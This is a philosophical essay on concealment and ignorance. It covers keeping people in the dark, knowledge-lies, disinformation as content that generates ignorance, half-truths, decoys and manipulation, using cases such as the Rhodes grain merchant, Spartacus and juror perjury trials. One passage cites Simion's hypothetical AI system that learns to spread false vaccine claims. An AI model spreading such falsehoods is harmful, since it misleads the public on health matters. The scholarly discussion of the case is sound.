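The merchant's case shows how artificial the separation can be. He wants the buyer not to know about the ships, and probably doesn't care whether her ignorance is disbelieving, suspending or deep, so it is hard to place him on Mahon's scale. He is easy to describe in Fallis's terms, because he intends her not to have a true belief, and any of the three kinds of ignorance would fulfil that intention.

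### Being partly in the dark

So far the target has either had a true belief or lacked one, but Fallis also extends his analysis to credences. In one natural version, the keeper intentionally causes the target's credence in a true proposition to be lower than it would otherwise have been.

A four-digit PIN illustrates why the extension is useful. A thief who knows nothing about the PIN has to choose among 10,000 possible numbers, so his credence in the correct one is 0.0001. If he watches the owner type the first three digits and she covers the last, ten possibilities remain and his credence rises to 0.1. He still does not believe of any particular number that it is the PIN, so he has made no progress in terms of all-or-nothing belief. His credences reflect how much he has learned, which is enough to get the money if the machine allows him ten attempts.

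The same version helps with a buyer who has a hunch that more grain is on its way. Suppose her credence is 0.7, and talking with the merchant's sailors would have raised it to 0.99. If 0.7 is enough for belief, she already has a true belief about the ships, so confining the crew does not keep her in the dark about them. Measured by credence, though, the merchant has kept her 0.29 further from the truth than she would have been. This plausibly describes what she has lost, since she might have refused to pay his price if she had been nearly certain.

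The merchant can keep something from the buyer without keeping her in the dark about the other ships. One of his sailors may have heard a false rumour that they sank, and would repeat it if he went ashore. By keeping this sailor on board, the merchant keeps the buyer in the dark about the rumour, but leaves her credence that the ships are coming higher than it would otherwise have been.

The main difficulty is that very small differences would also count. If a remark from the merchant would have raised her credence from 0.98 to 0.99, it seems an exaggeration to say that his silence keeps her in the dark. Fallis's analysis would need either to set a minimum difference or to allow that people can be in the dark to different degrees. The second option is quite natural and causes less trouble here than for deception, where most definitions require a false belief.

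### Whether concealing is deceptive

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses "conceal" more narrowly, for doing things to hide information, and argues that concealing in this sense is deceptive even when it does not aim at a false belief. Her view comes from a debate about bald-faced lies, which do not seem to aim at deceiving anyone. In Carson's standard example, a student has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean knows. But the dean never punishes anyone who does not confess, so the student says, "I didn't cheat." She seems to be lying, although she has no hope that he will believe her.

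Several philosophers have removed deception from the definition of lying. Lackey (2013) thinks this went too far. On her definition, a person lies if she states something she believes to be false and intends to be *deceptive* in stating it. Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, reports how Lackey explains the last condition in a later book: deceiving someone involves aiming to give them a false belief, but aiming to conceal information from them is enough for being deceptive.

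Lackey counts concealing information as deceptive, but not merely withholding it. In her example, an owner is trying to find a new home for a puppy that is not housebroken. If a visitor doesn't ask about this and the owner doesn't mention it, the owner only withholds the information. If he throws away all the training pads before the visitor arrives, he conceals it. Similarly, a merchant who only keeps quiet about the ships is not deceptive, but one who confines his crew is. Lackey's notion therefore covers much of what Chisholm and Feehan call negative deception by commission, but not negative deception by omission.

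The notion of keeping someone in the dark applies well to a lie told to protect a person's identity. The Roman general Crassus asks a group of recaptured slaves which of them is Spartacus, and one after another they claim to be him. They need not expect Crassus to believe any of them. They want to stop him from finding out who the real Spartacus is, and if they succeed, they keep him in the dark without giving him a false belief about which of them it is.

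It works less well for the cheating student, because the dean already knows what she did. She can refuse to give him the confession he needs for his procedure, but it would not tell him anything new. Fallis (2015) argues that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible notion of deception. Lackey worries that separating lying from deception removes an obvious explanation of why lying is wrong, but Fallis doubts that this is as serious a problem as she thinks.

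Such cases might involve an intention to deceive in other ways. Krstić (2021) considers a gambler who tells his wife that he was not gambling after she has caught him with that afternoon's betting tickets. He may hope to make her slightly less confident, perhaps by adding that the tickets belong to a friend. This is credible for the gambler, but the student has no similar hope. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, suggest that bald-faced liars like her aim to deceive an institution, such as a court or a university, and not the individuals who represent it. This fits Scheppele's view that groups can be the targets of secrecy. It requires that an institution can lack a belief that its own dean holds, which is easier to accept if what the institution "believes" depends on its official record.

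Ordinary judgements give Lackey some support. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska cite a 2016 study by Jörg Meibauer in which participants classified typical bald-faced lies both as lies and as deceptive. But this does not show that the participants were thinking of concealment. They may have thought that anyone who lies is being deceptive, or they may have been judging the speaker's character.

Schäfer objects to the distinction between withholding and concealing. Lackey describes a devoutly Christian teacher, Stella, who believes in creationism but tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she thinks she ought to teach what the scientific evidence supports. Lackey says that Stella is not lying, because she only withholds her own beliefs, which she considers irrelevant to her teaching. Schäfer argues that, by this distinction, Stella is lying. The difficulty is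 that Stella asserts the opposite of what she believes, rather than just leaving her opinion out, and her pupils will naturally assume that she believes what she tells them.

A more general problem is that people often hide things without being deceptive. The bank customer encrypts her password to hide it from hackers, so Lackey's condition would make her deceptive towards them. But a hacker who finds the encrypted file isn't deceived, because he knows that it contains something he can't read.

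The puppy example is more convincing because a visitor who sees a clean floor with no training pads may well conclude that the puppy is housebroken. If the owner threw the pads away so that the visitor would think this, he was trying to cause a false belief and was being deceptive in the ordinary sense. If he had instead locked them in a cupboard marked "Private", he would still have hidden them, but it is much less clear that he would have been deceptive.

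## Taking away knowledge while the belief stays

On Fallis's analysis, people are in the dark about something when they lack a true belief about it. But someone concealing information can also take away what makes a true belief knowledge. He can undermine the target's grounds for the belief, or change her surroundings so that she is right only by luck. Neither method has to give her a false belief about the matter, and sometimes she still believes the truth.

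### Misleading defeaters

A defeater is evidence that removes the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, such as news of a storm on the route from Alexandria. Others cast doubt on the source, as the merchant did when he pointed out that the fisherman had been wrong before. In the earlier version of that case, this left the buyer unsure what to think. Suppose instead that she stubbornly goes on believing that ships are coming. Her belief is still true, because the fisherman did see them. But she now has a reason to distrust her only source and no evidence to counter it, so on the usual view she no longer knows that ships are coming, even though the merchant has said nothing false.

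A keeper may not even need evidence. In *Knowledge and Disinformation*, the philosopher Mona Simion discusses "epistemic anxiety", a term she takes from Jennifer Nagel. One of her examples is the question "Are you really sure he loves you?", followed by the suggestion that he might just be an excellent actor. This gives no evidence that he is acting. According to Simion, it works by falsely implying that the possibility is relevant. The merchant could similarly ask the buyer if she is sure the fisherman didn't mistake a few fishing boats for a grain fleet.

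A defeater can also do damage without destroying the knowledge it targets. If someone gives Anna misleading reasons to doubt that her name is Anna, she may stay confident enough to know her own name. But Simion says she no longer knows how likely it is that her name is Anna, because she now thinks it much less probable than it really is.

The merchant may gain the buyer's silence by defeating her belief, even if she keeps it and, presumably, still refuses to pay famine prices. Benton, in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, works from the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. He infers that someone who accepts this rule should not assert something if she believes she doesn't know it. A buyer who sees that the fisherman's word is no longer enough to give her knowledge may therefore keep her opinion to herself, and the news will not reach the merchant's other customers.

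### Unreliable surroundings

A keeper can take away knowledge without giving the target any new evidence. Marsili's *Lying* describes a boy, Bucocchio, who has hidden 20 liras in a pocket and does not realise that the pocket has developed a hole. (Marsili uses the case to argue that people can lie about things they don't know.) Even if no money has fallen out, Marsili says, Bucocchio does not know that he has at least 15 liras on him, because his belief is "lucky and unsafe". Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. A classmate who cut the hole on purpose would take away Bucocchio's knowledge without removing any money or changing the boy's evidence or belief.

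The tourist in the district of barn façades is in a similar position, and someone could put her there deliberately. Suppose a landowner doesn't want strangers to know which building on his land is a barn, so he surrounds the real one with nine façades. A tourist who stops at a random building and takes it for a barn will be wrong nine times out of ten. If she happens to stop at the real barn, her belief is true, but she still doesn't know it's a barn if knowledge requires safety. Some philosophers disagree, because she is looking at a real barn and her eyesight is fine.

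The landowner's plan is mostly ordinary deception. It removes knowledge without causing a false belief only when it fails, so it is an odd method for anyone who wants that particular result. But façades also work on people who know about them. A thief who knows that nine of the ten buildings are fake, but can't tell which, has a credence of 0.1 that any given one is the barn. He isn't mistaken about any of them, but he doesn't know where to break in, which may be all the landowner wanted.

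### Flooding the target with rival claims

Rival statements can work like façades. In *Beyond Belief*, Harris (2023) discusses the stories that the Kremlin and affiliated media spread after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. In one story, Ukrainian fighter jets had attacked the plane on American instructions. In another, NATO had been trying to attack Vladimir Putin's private jet. Anyone trying to convince the public of one story would have had good reason not to spread the other. Harris concludes that some disinformation is meant only to stop people from believing the truth. He borrows the word "disorientation" from Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who use it for the condition of people who can no longer tell truth from falsehood or work out where to go for help. He adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have similarly promoted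 doubt about the dangers of their products, without trying to convince anyone outright that the products were harmless.

Suppose a reader learns the cause of a crash from a careful investigation, then comes across half a dozen other explanations. She may still believe the investigators, but if she doesn't know how to judge the sources, she can no longer say why their report deserves more trust than the rest. A reader who can see that the other explanations all come from an interested party probably still knows what happened.

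In practice, flooding usually creates false beliefs. Some people will believe one of the stories, and others will decide that nobody can ever find out the truth. That conclusion is also false, though it is a mistake about the available evidence rather than about the aircraft.

### Knowledge-lies

Harris compares this kind of flooding to the lies of the slaves who all claim to be Spartacus. The philosopher Roy Sorensen used this example in 2010 to illustrate what he calls knowledge-lies. By his definition, quoted in *Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss, 2017), a false claim is a knowledge-lie if the speaker intends to prevent the hearer from knowing that it is untrue, but does not intend to deceive the hearer into believing it. Each lying slave wants to keep Crassus from knowing that the claim is false. If Crassus can't rule anyone out, he can't find the real Spartacus by elimination.

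Sorensen thinks a person can lie without intending to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, and an assertion needs only "narrow plausibility", meaning that someone with nothing else to go on might believe it. Any one slave's claim to be Spartacus passes this test, although Crassus knows at most one of the claims can be true. Benton also counts most such statements as lies, because the speaker intends to present himself as believing something he thinks is false.

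A simplified example with numbers shows what the slaves achieve. A searcher has six prisoners and knows only that one of them is the leader, so he starts with a credence of 1/6 in each. If the leader alone stands up, the searcher becomes nearly certain who he is. If all six stand up, the searcher's credence in each is 1/6 again. The last row adds an ordinary lie, in which a prisoner who isn't the leader stands up alone and the searcher believes him. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between the searcher's six credences and the truth, which is 1 for the leader and 0 for everyone else.

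| Who stands up | Credence in the leader | Credence in each innocent man | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| The leader alone | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| All six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| One innocent man alone | 0.01 | 0.95 for the man standing, 0.01 for the other four | 1.88 |

Julia Staffel replied to Sorensen in 2011 that such lies usually do deceive. Krauss finds the reply convincing and says that Fallis makes the same point. As Krauss explains it, the hearer becomes more confident in the false claim even if he does not end up believing it. In the table, the searcher's credence that any given innocent man is the leader is 1/6 when all six stand up, but it would have been 0.01 if the leader had stood up alone.

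Whether Staffel's reply works depends on what the searcher's credences are compared with. Before anybody stood up, his credence that each innocent man was the leader was already 1/6, so the lies did not raise it. If the leader would otherwise have given himself away, the lies stopped it from falling. That is enough for Staffel's purposes, since many accounts of deception include making someone *keep* a false belief that he would have lost. If the leader would have stayed seated, the lies made no difference to the searcher's credences.

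The case gets more complicated when we consider the prisoners one at a time. Suppose that the leader and four others are already standing, and that the searcher has a credence of 1/5 for each of them that he is the leader, and almost 0 for the sixth man. When the sixth man stands up, the searcher's credence in him rises to 1/6, just as Staffel says. But the searcher's credence in each of the other four liars falls from 1/5 to 1/6, so the sixth man makes his comrades' false claims less credible. The searcher's total credence that the leader is one of the liars rises only from 4/5 to 5/6. This fits Sorensen's remark, reported by Harris, that the later speakers in particular can't plausibly be trying to cause a false belief.

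Staffel's reply may also count too much as deception. Anyone whose credences are consistent becomes more confident that a proposition is false by exactly as much as he becomes less confident that it is true. So if any increase in confidence in a falsehood counts as being deceived, nobody can make another person less sure of a truth without deceiving him. Some philosophers may welcome this. *A functional analysis of human deception* defines misleading someone as causing "a false belief or less accurate credence", which covers the six prisoners. But this definition removes the difference between leaving the searcher uncertain and sending him after the wrong man, and the table suggests that the difference is considerable. The ordinary lie produces more than twice as much inaccuracy as the six claims together. And when all six stand up instead of the leader alone, about five sixths of the added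 inaccuracy comes from the searcher's lost confidence in the leader, and only one sixth from his raised credence in the innocent men. So Staffel is right that knowledge-lies make the hearer more confident in something false, but this is the smaller part of their effect.

Krstić (2017), in *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined*, defends Sorensen differently. On his account, a knowledge-liar wants the hearer to stop trusting *all* testimony on the question, not to take the lie as evidence for anything, since "in a room full of obvious liars, you will trust no one" (abstract). In the example, the searcher's credence in the innocent men would then be higher than 0.01 only because he no longer trusts the leader's own admission, which was the evidence against them.

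With six prisoners, this account and Staffel's predict the same credences. Their predictions would differ if a seventh prisoner stayed in his seat. If the searcher treats each claim as weak evidence, he will nearly rule out the seated man and have a credence of about 1/6 in each of the others. If he disregards all the claims, he will have a credence of 1/7 in each of the seven. The second result seems more realistic for a searcher who realises that the prisoners are protecting someone, because the leader might be the one keeping quiet. Krstić is therefore probably right about how some knowledge-lies work. His account doesn't refute Staffel's claim about the result, since 1/7 is still much more than 0.01, but it makes it more plausible that the liars never intended that result.

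In all these versions, the searcher lacks both knowledge and a true belief about who the leader is, but he could lack only the knowledge. According to the abstract of *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies*, a knowledge-liar aims to prevent someone from knowing a true claim, "but not necessarily from believing" it. A searcher who picked out the leader at the start because of a dislike of his face, and who stays convinced no matter who stands up, has a true belief about who the leader is but doesn't know it.

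### Disinformation as content that generates ignorance

Simion bases her general account of disinformation on the idea that people can damage knowledge without spreading falsehoods. Other authors usually say that disinformation is false, that it aims to produce false beliefs, or both. She gives counterexamples to each claim.

A motorist who is almost out of petrol asks whether there is a station nearby. A local man says there is one a mile down the road, though he knows it closed years ago. The building is still there, so his answer may be literally true, but the motorist naturally concludes that he can buy petrol there. This is disinformation without a false statement, but it still works by causing a false belief.

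In another case, a trusted village journalist gives unreasonable weight to any scientific disagreement, however isolated. She reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and about the safety of vaccines. This is true, since a few do. She doesn't mean to mislead anyone, but from then on the villagers hesitate whenever they hear an expert say that vaccines are safe. Simion calls this a classic case of spreading disinformation.

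She also imagines an AI system that learns to spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, although its designers never intended this and nobody benefits from it. Her last example is people who pass on conspiracy theories because they believe them, and so mean to inform others.

The journalist's case is the most relevant here, because the villagers seem to lose knowledge without gaining a false belief about vaccines. But it is less clear-cut than Simion suggests, because viewers who hear on the news that scientists disagree will probably assume, falsely, that the disagreement is substantial. To rule out any false belief, the journalist would have to add that only a handful of scientists have doubts, and then her report would be much less likely to make the villagers hesitate.

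According to Simion, a piece of communicated content is disinformation in a context if it has a disposition to generate or increase ignorance there under normal conditions. She also gives a version in terms of probability. If *p* is a true proposition and *r* is a signal, then *r* carries disinformation about *p* for a particular audience when

P(*p* | *r*) < P(*p*).

These are probabilities on the audience's evidence, rather than the audience's credences. For Simion, that evidence consists of facts the audience is in a position to know. A person can therefore be a victim of disinformation without changing her mind. Someone who irrationally refuses to believe that vaccines are safe still has good evidence available to her that they are, and a misleading report can weaken that evidence. Simion considers this a strength of the account, because it explains how disinformation can harm people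 who are already badly placed to learn the truth. The stubborn grain buyer is the opposite case, because she keeps her true belief while the merchant's remark makes the ships less probable on her evidence.

The probability version does not cover every way of destroying knowledge. A tourist who never notices the landowner's façades gets no information from them about the real barn, and cutting a hole in Bucocchio's pocket sends him no signal.

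Simion's account of disinformation may also be too broad. If I truthfully tell you that it is raining, and you know that Mary dislikes rain, I have given you evidence that she isn't out for a walk. If she is out walking, the account implies that I have disinformed you. Simion accepts this, and explains that it sounds wrong to say so because nobody was talking about Mary, which makes the accusation irrelevant. She adds that people can disinform others blamelessly, just as they can do other bad things blamelessly.

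This explanation does not help with a case from Sandy Goldberg. Everyone wrongly thinks that a certain man always lies, so when he says something true, they become less confident of it. By the probability version, his statement is disinformation about the very thing he is talking about. That sounds odd, and irrelevance can't be the reason. Simion can still say that the man is not to blame, but it seems more natural to say that his bad reputation prevented him from informing anybody.

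Harris agrees with Simion that disinformation need not aim at false beliefs, but he thinks it requires an intention to manipulate its audience. He doubts that the system spreading vaccine claims produces disinformation rather than mere misinformation or fake news, and admits that the disagreement may come down to intuition. His condition would also exclude the journalist. The dispute matters less for concealment, because a keeper acts intentionally by definition. A merchant who deliberately misled the village about its evidence would be spreading disinformation on both accounts.

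### Whether the target is in the dark

The stubborn buyer and the tourist at the real barn believe the truth without knowing it, so they are ignorant if ignorance is the lack of knowledge, but not if it is the lack of true belief. By Fallis's analysis, nobody has kept them in the dark, though an analysis that required only a lack of knowledge would include them. The searcher who has no idea which of the six prisoners is the leader is ignorant on either account, because he lacks both the knowledge and the true belief.

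It would be strange to say that the landowner keeps the tourist in the dark about a barn she sees and recognises as one. The buyer's case is less clear. She still believes the truth only because she ignored a good reason to give up her belief, and the merchant's remark would have put a more reasonable customer in the dark. Fallis's analysis describes the result correctly but leaves out what the merchant did to her evidence.

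Knowledge matters more when the target has a rule against acting without it. Suppose Crassus will execute only a man he *knows* to be Spartacus. He correctly suspects one of the slaves, and remains privately convinced even after the others have stood up. By the first account he is not ignorant of who Spartacus is, but their lies may still save Spartacus's life. They can do so only if Crassus notices that he no longer knows, so the lies still have to change his belief about whether he knows. The tourist, by contrast, never learns about the façades, so she behaves exactly as she would have if the landowner had not built them.

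## How hiding produces false beliefs, and how false beliefs hide

People who lack a piece of information often guess at it from what others say and leave out, so someone who only hides a fact can cause a false belief about it. A false belief can also keep a fact hidden, because a person who thinks she has the answer has little reason to keep looking.

### Silence where an answer is due

A listener can learn something from silence only if she has some idea of when the other person would speak. In a courtroom this may be quite clear. *People v. Meza* (Brauer, 1987) describes jury selection for Arthur Ramirez's 1984 burglary trial in California. One prospective juror, Eric Meza, was the brother of Ramirez's wife. The prospective jurors had sworn to answer truthfully. The judge introduced Ramirez and his lawyer and asked whether anybody knew them. One person spoke up and another raised a hand.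 The judge asked if there was anybody else and remarked that he saw no hands. Meza neither spoke nor raised his hand, and he got a seat on the jury.

Before he asked, the judge presumably didn't know who in the room knew the defendant. Afterwards he reasonably believed that only two people did, because anyone else who knew Ramirez should have responded. The truth came out the next day, when Meza explained that he wanted Ramirez to go back to prison because of how he had treated Meza's sister.

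The lower court dismissed the perjury charge against Meza, ruling that a failure to respond cannot be perjury. The appeal court reversed this decision, noting that judges who question jurors as a group routinely take silence to mean "No". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Meza was found guilty, but according to Boren (1998), in *Cabe v. Superior Court*, the appeal court left open whether Meza *intended* his silence to mean "No", leaving that to whoever decided the facts at trial. A juror who had not heard the question would have given the judge the same false belief without stating anything. If Meza intended his silence as an answer, he may well have lied.

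The merchant at Rhodes could do the same. Suppose a buyer asks the newly arrived traders whether anyone has seen other grain ships, and the merchant stays quiet. She will conclude that there are none if she expects all the traders to answer honestly, but not if she expects merchants to keep such news to themselves.

### Partial answers and half-truths

An incomplete answer can mislead in much the same way. In the case that Boren decided, a judge asked prospective jurors, in a single question, whether they or anyone in their immediate family had ever been arrested. Angelo Cabe truthfully replied that one of his sons had, but did not mention that he had been arrested too.

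Someone who hears this reply starts with no belief about Cabe's own record and will probably conclude, falsely, that he has never been arrested. This conclusion is an *implicature*, something a hearer infers from an utterance beyond its literal meaning. It depends on Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires. Cabe must know whether he has been arrested, and the judge has just asked him, so a cooperative speaker in his position would have mentioned any arrest.

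The inference fails if the hearer suspects that the speaker is holding something back. Boren pointed out that the answer might equally have meant that Cabe was refusing to answer the rest of the question, and said that the judge should have asked again. The court ordered the perjury charge dismissed because the answer was literally true, relying on a 1973 US Supreme Court decision about the film producer Samuel Bronston. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a large personal account for about five years. The Supreme Court accepted that in casual conversation people might reasonably take his answer to mean that he had never had a personal account, but it held that a questioner has to notice an evasion and follow it up.

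These decisions concern perjury and do not show that partial answers are less misleading than silence. Partial answers may even be more misleading, because a partly answered question seems settled.

Grice's best-known example of implicature is a reference letter that praises a student only for trivial things, from which the reader infers that the student is not very good. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) gives a version in which the student is brilliant, but her professor wants to push her out of academia. He writes, truthfully, that her English is excellent and that she has attended tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the professor would have mentioned her philosophical ability if she had any, and so comes to believe that she has none.

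In a half-truth, the speaker also leaves something out, but what he does say suggests the false conclusion. In one of Barber's examples, a speaker who wants people to think she grew up as an orphan tells them that when she was two, her parents "went to the top of their high-rise and jumped". The listeners, who had no opinion about her parents before, now believe that they killed themselves, when in fact they were jumping on a trampoline on the roof. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but does not mention that she went on a date with him the night before. John believes that she has not seen him, just as he would have if she had said so. Fallis points out in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths can be just as misleading as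 outright lies.

### A default expectation left standing

Sometimes the target makes an assumption and the deceiver only has to leave it uncorrected. Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* analyses a story that the logician Raymond Smullyan told about his childhood. On the morning of 1 April 1925, Raymond was in bed with flu when his older brother Emile announced that it was April Fool's Day and said, "I will deceive you as you have never been deceived before." Raymond waited all day for the trick, but none came. Late that night, Emile got him to agree that he had expected to be deceived and that Emile had not done it. Emile then claimed that he had therefore deceived him.

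Before the announcement, Raymond had no particular belief about whether his brother Emile would deceive him. Afterwards, he believed that Emile would deceive him by *doing* something. Emile had not said this, but it is the natural way to understand the announcement, and Icard calls it a misleading default. By the evening, Raymond also falsely believed that Emile had not deceived him.

Afterwards, Raymond was puzzled. If Emile had not deceived him, then he had not got what he expected, so Emile had deceived him after all. But if Emile *had* deceived him, then he had got exactly what he expected, so how had he been deceived? Icard replies that Raymond correctly expected a deception but was mistaken about what kind it would be. The first half of the puzzle leads to a contradiction only because it starts from the false assumption that Emile did not deceive him.

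Meza's silence gave the judge a false belief about an existing fact, his relationship with Ramirez. Raymond, however, already had his belief by breakfast, and Emile made it false by doing nothing. If Emile had put salt in the sugar bowl, Raymond would have been right. Icard therefore describes Emile as deceiving both by commission, through the announcement, and by omission. Emile did not lie in the traditional sense, because he believed what he said, but Icard leaves open whether misleading defaults might count as lies under a broader definition.

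### Hiding what one knows

Francis Bacon's essay *Of Simulation and Dissimulation* (1625) explains why people who want only to keep a secret often end up deceiving. Bacon distinguishes three degrees of hiding oneself: secrecy, where a man gives others nothing to go on; dissimulation, where he gives signs that he is not what he really is; and simulation, where he actively pretends to be something he is not. Bacon thinks secrecy rarely works alone, because people will question a man until he shows which way he leans. If he refuses to speak, they will learn as much from his silence as from his words. So anyone who wants to keep a secret has to dissemble a little.

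*Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) uses "dissimulation" slightly differently from Bacon, to mean hiding what is true, and "simulation" to mean presenting what is false. Putting an object behind a screen is dissimulation in this sense, but it is closer to what Bacon calls secrecy because it need not suggest anything false.

Bacon's point about questions also explains why hiding a fact often requires hiding that one knows it. Suppose the buyer at Rhodes realises that the merchant must know whether other ships are coming. If she asks him and he refuses to answer, she will suspect that they are, since he would gladly have told her if they weren't. He does better to make her think that he doesn't know.

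A person who hides a fact can leave someone undecided about it and still deceive her about what he knows. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives a simple example, though he uses it to make a different point. Smith is in a bad mood when a passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he says "No clue!" because he is afraid of further questions. The passer-by walks on, knowing no more about the street than before, but now falsely believing that Smith doesn't know the answer. Icard and Fervari describe the general condition for verbal dissimulation as a mismatch between how uncertain the speaker is and how uncertain he wants to appear.

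A keeper needs to hide that he knows the answer mainly when his wish to stay silent depends on what the answer is. The merchant would refuse to answer only if the answer were bad for his prices, so his refusal reveals that it is. A thief knows that the owner of a bank card knows her PIN, but she would refuse to tell him whatever the number was, so he learns nothing about it from her refusal.

### Cover stories, decoys and misdirection

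A cover story protects a secret by giving people a false answer. According to Fallis in *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?*, James Clapper lied to Congress about data collection in order to keep the public ignorant of how much of their communication was under surveillance. On this reading, he caused a false belief as a means of keeping people ignorant. A citizen who had suspected mass surveillance but trusted Clapper would have come to believe that it was not happening. If he had declined to answer, she would have kept her suspicion and might have tried to find out more.

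A cover story can be true. Barber retells an old story about Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop whose persecutors were chasing him by boat. When they had almost caught up, he turned his boat round and approached them in disguise. They asked if he had seen Athanasius, and he said Athanasius was near and they would soon pass him if they hurried. They had believed he was ahead of them, which was true until the boats met. His answer kept them believing it while he escaped.

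A keeper can use a decoy to give a searcher something to find. Icard and Fervari mention that stage magicians have helped armies trick their enemies with fake tanks. Suppose the real tanks are in one of ten valleys, and the enemy can photograph two valleys a day. Without a decoy, the enemy does not know where the tanks are, but he will find them within five days. If he photographs convincing dummies on the first day, he will believe he has found the tanks and may stop searching. The risk is that he recognises the dummies. He can then rule out that valley, assuming nobody would hide real tanks among the fakes, and his credence in each of the other nine rises from 1/10 to 1/9.

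The French Drop, a classic magic trick, combines hiding and showing in a single movement. The magician holds a coin in her left hand and appears to pass it to her right, but she palms it, keeping it hidden in her left. Icard and Fervari classify the palming as dissimulation, because the hand blocks the audience's view of the coin, and the fake pass as simulation, because it shows them a transfer that does not take place. The spectators, who knew the coin was in her left hand, now believe it is in her right.

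Suppose a magician palms a coin in her left hand while pretending to pass it to her right. Neither step would be much use alone. If she only palmed the coin, the audience would still believe it was in her left hand, where they last saw it. If she faked the pass without palming the coin, they would see it stay in her left hand. They lose their false belief when she opens her empty right hand, but by then they have been watching the wrong hand and may have no idea where the coin went.

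### Manipulation without deception

A person can also cause a false belief without hiding anything or saying anything untrue. In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen describes a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers then falsely believe that the blue pills are more potent than a rival's orange ones. He also describes a homeowner who leads buyers to overestimate a house's market value by making it smell of fresh pine. Cohen says that the company and the homeowner manipulate people but do not deceive them. A pill has to be some colour, and no colour is true or false. Kant's example of packing a bag is different, because people understand packing to mean that someone is about to travel.

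According to Cohen, deceivers give their victims the wrong information, while manipulators interfere with how people reason about the information they have. He thinks manipulators can do this even with true statements. For example, if one shop charges 3 per cent extra for payment by credit card and the shop next door describes the same terms as a discount for cash, most people conclude that the second shop is cheaper. A doctor could also give a patient so much accurate detail that the patient misunderstands it. Cohen finds it absurd to describe telling the whole truth as deception.

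This is persuasive for the blue pills, but less so for the buried detail. Suppose the merchant describes his voyage to the buyer for an hour and mentions the other ships only once, in the middle, so that she will miss it and conclude that there are none. He has told her the news, but hidden it about as well as if he had left it out. It is not clear why hiding it this way, among true statements, should rule out deception.

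Cohen also discusses a bold lie. A tells B something so implausible that B doesn't believe it at first. B then reasons that A wouldn't risk saying it unless it were true, and so comes to believe it, as A planned. Cohen counts this only as manipulation, because B's mistake is about how bold A is. But B ends up believing the falsehood A told him, and he believes it because A told him. People often trust a statement because lying about it would be risky, so by Cohen's argument many ordinary lies would also count only as manipulation.

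In his later article, Cohen argues that manipulation and deception only partly overlap. Radim Bělohrad, among others, has held that all manipulation is deceptive, on the grounds that manipulators conceal their intentions and so give people false beliefs about what is on their minds. Cohen's counterexample is a mother who reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her, to influence a decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees through this at once and gives in anyway, so she has been manipulated without being mistaken about anything. Bělohrad would call such cases coercion, but Cohen replies that this makes open seduction coercion too. Doctors who prescribe a company's drugs because they enjoy the attention of its attractive sales representatives would then be acting under coercion, which is hard to believe.

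Cohen adds that manipulators who do conceal their intentions are not always deceiving. Nicole's neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since his stroke, but he used to be proud of his carpentry. She could buy the shelf she needs, but asks him to make it so that he will feel useful. Isaac thinks she is asking because she wants help. Cohen says that she has told him the truth and has no duty to announce her motives. This example is less convincing than the one about the mother, because Nicole does more than keep quiet about her motives. She expects Isaac to misunderstand why she is asking, and her plan depends on it, so one could call it a kind deception.

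Other philosophers have held that all deception is manipulative. Cohen's counterexample is Larry, who tells strangers believable false stories purely because he enjoys inventing them, and does not care how they affect anyone. But if deceiving requires an intention to cause a false belief, Larry may not be deceiving anyone either. Smith on the street corner is a better counterexample, because he wants the passer-by to believe him but does not play on the man's feelings or weaknesses, or try to draw him into a scheme. The mother, by contrast, manipulates without deceiving. A merchant who used a buyer's fears for her children to convince her that no ships were coming would be both manipulating and deceiving her.

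### Distraction and doubt

Distraction hides evidence by diverting attention. Icard and Fervari describe a person who looks out of a window, absorbed in her thoughts, and forms no belief about a car moving along the street in front of her. Someone can also cause this inattention deliberately. If a sail appears on the horizon while the merchant is talking to a buyer, he can drop a jar of oil at her feet. She had no belief about other ships before and still has none. The merchant has made her miss some evidence, but unlike the magician with her fake pass, he has not shown her anything false. The effect may not last, because she can look up again as soon as she has dealt with the oil.

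A speaker can lower the target's confidence by creating doubt. One way is what Icard calls "pretending to deceive", which means making people disbelieve a truth by arousing suspicion about its source. For example, the merchant could tell the buyer about the ships so shiftily that she doesn't trust him. She may only become unsure about the ships, but she will falsely believe that he is trying to trick her.

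A person can doubt something without believing anything false, so the merchant's truthful remark about the fisherman may not give the buyer a false belief. But if she decides that the fisherman is a liar, she has a false belief about him, even if she keeps an open mind about the ships.

### Aim, means or side effect

Many of these cases combine hiding with false belief. We can classify them by asking two questions about the part the false belief plays in the keeper's plan.

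First, suppose the keeper could ensure, without effort or risk, that the target never learned the fact and never believed anything false about it. If he would still want her to have the false belief, then that belief is his aim. Emile would not have been satisfied if his brother had slept through the day and never wondered about a trick. The homeowner with the pine scent also wants buyers to overestimate the house's value, so it would not be enough for them to have no opinion of it.

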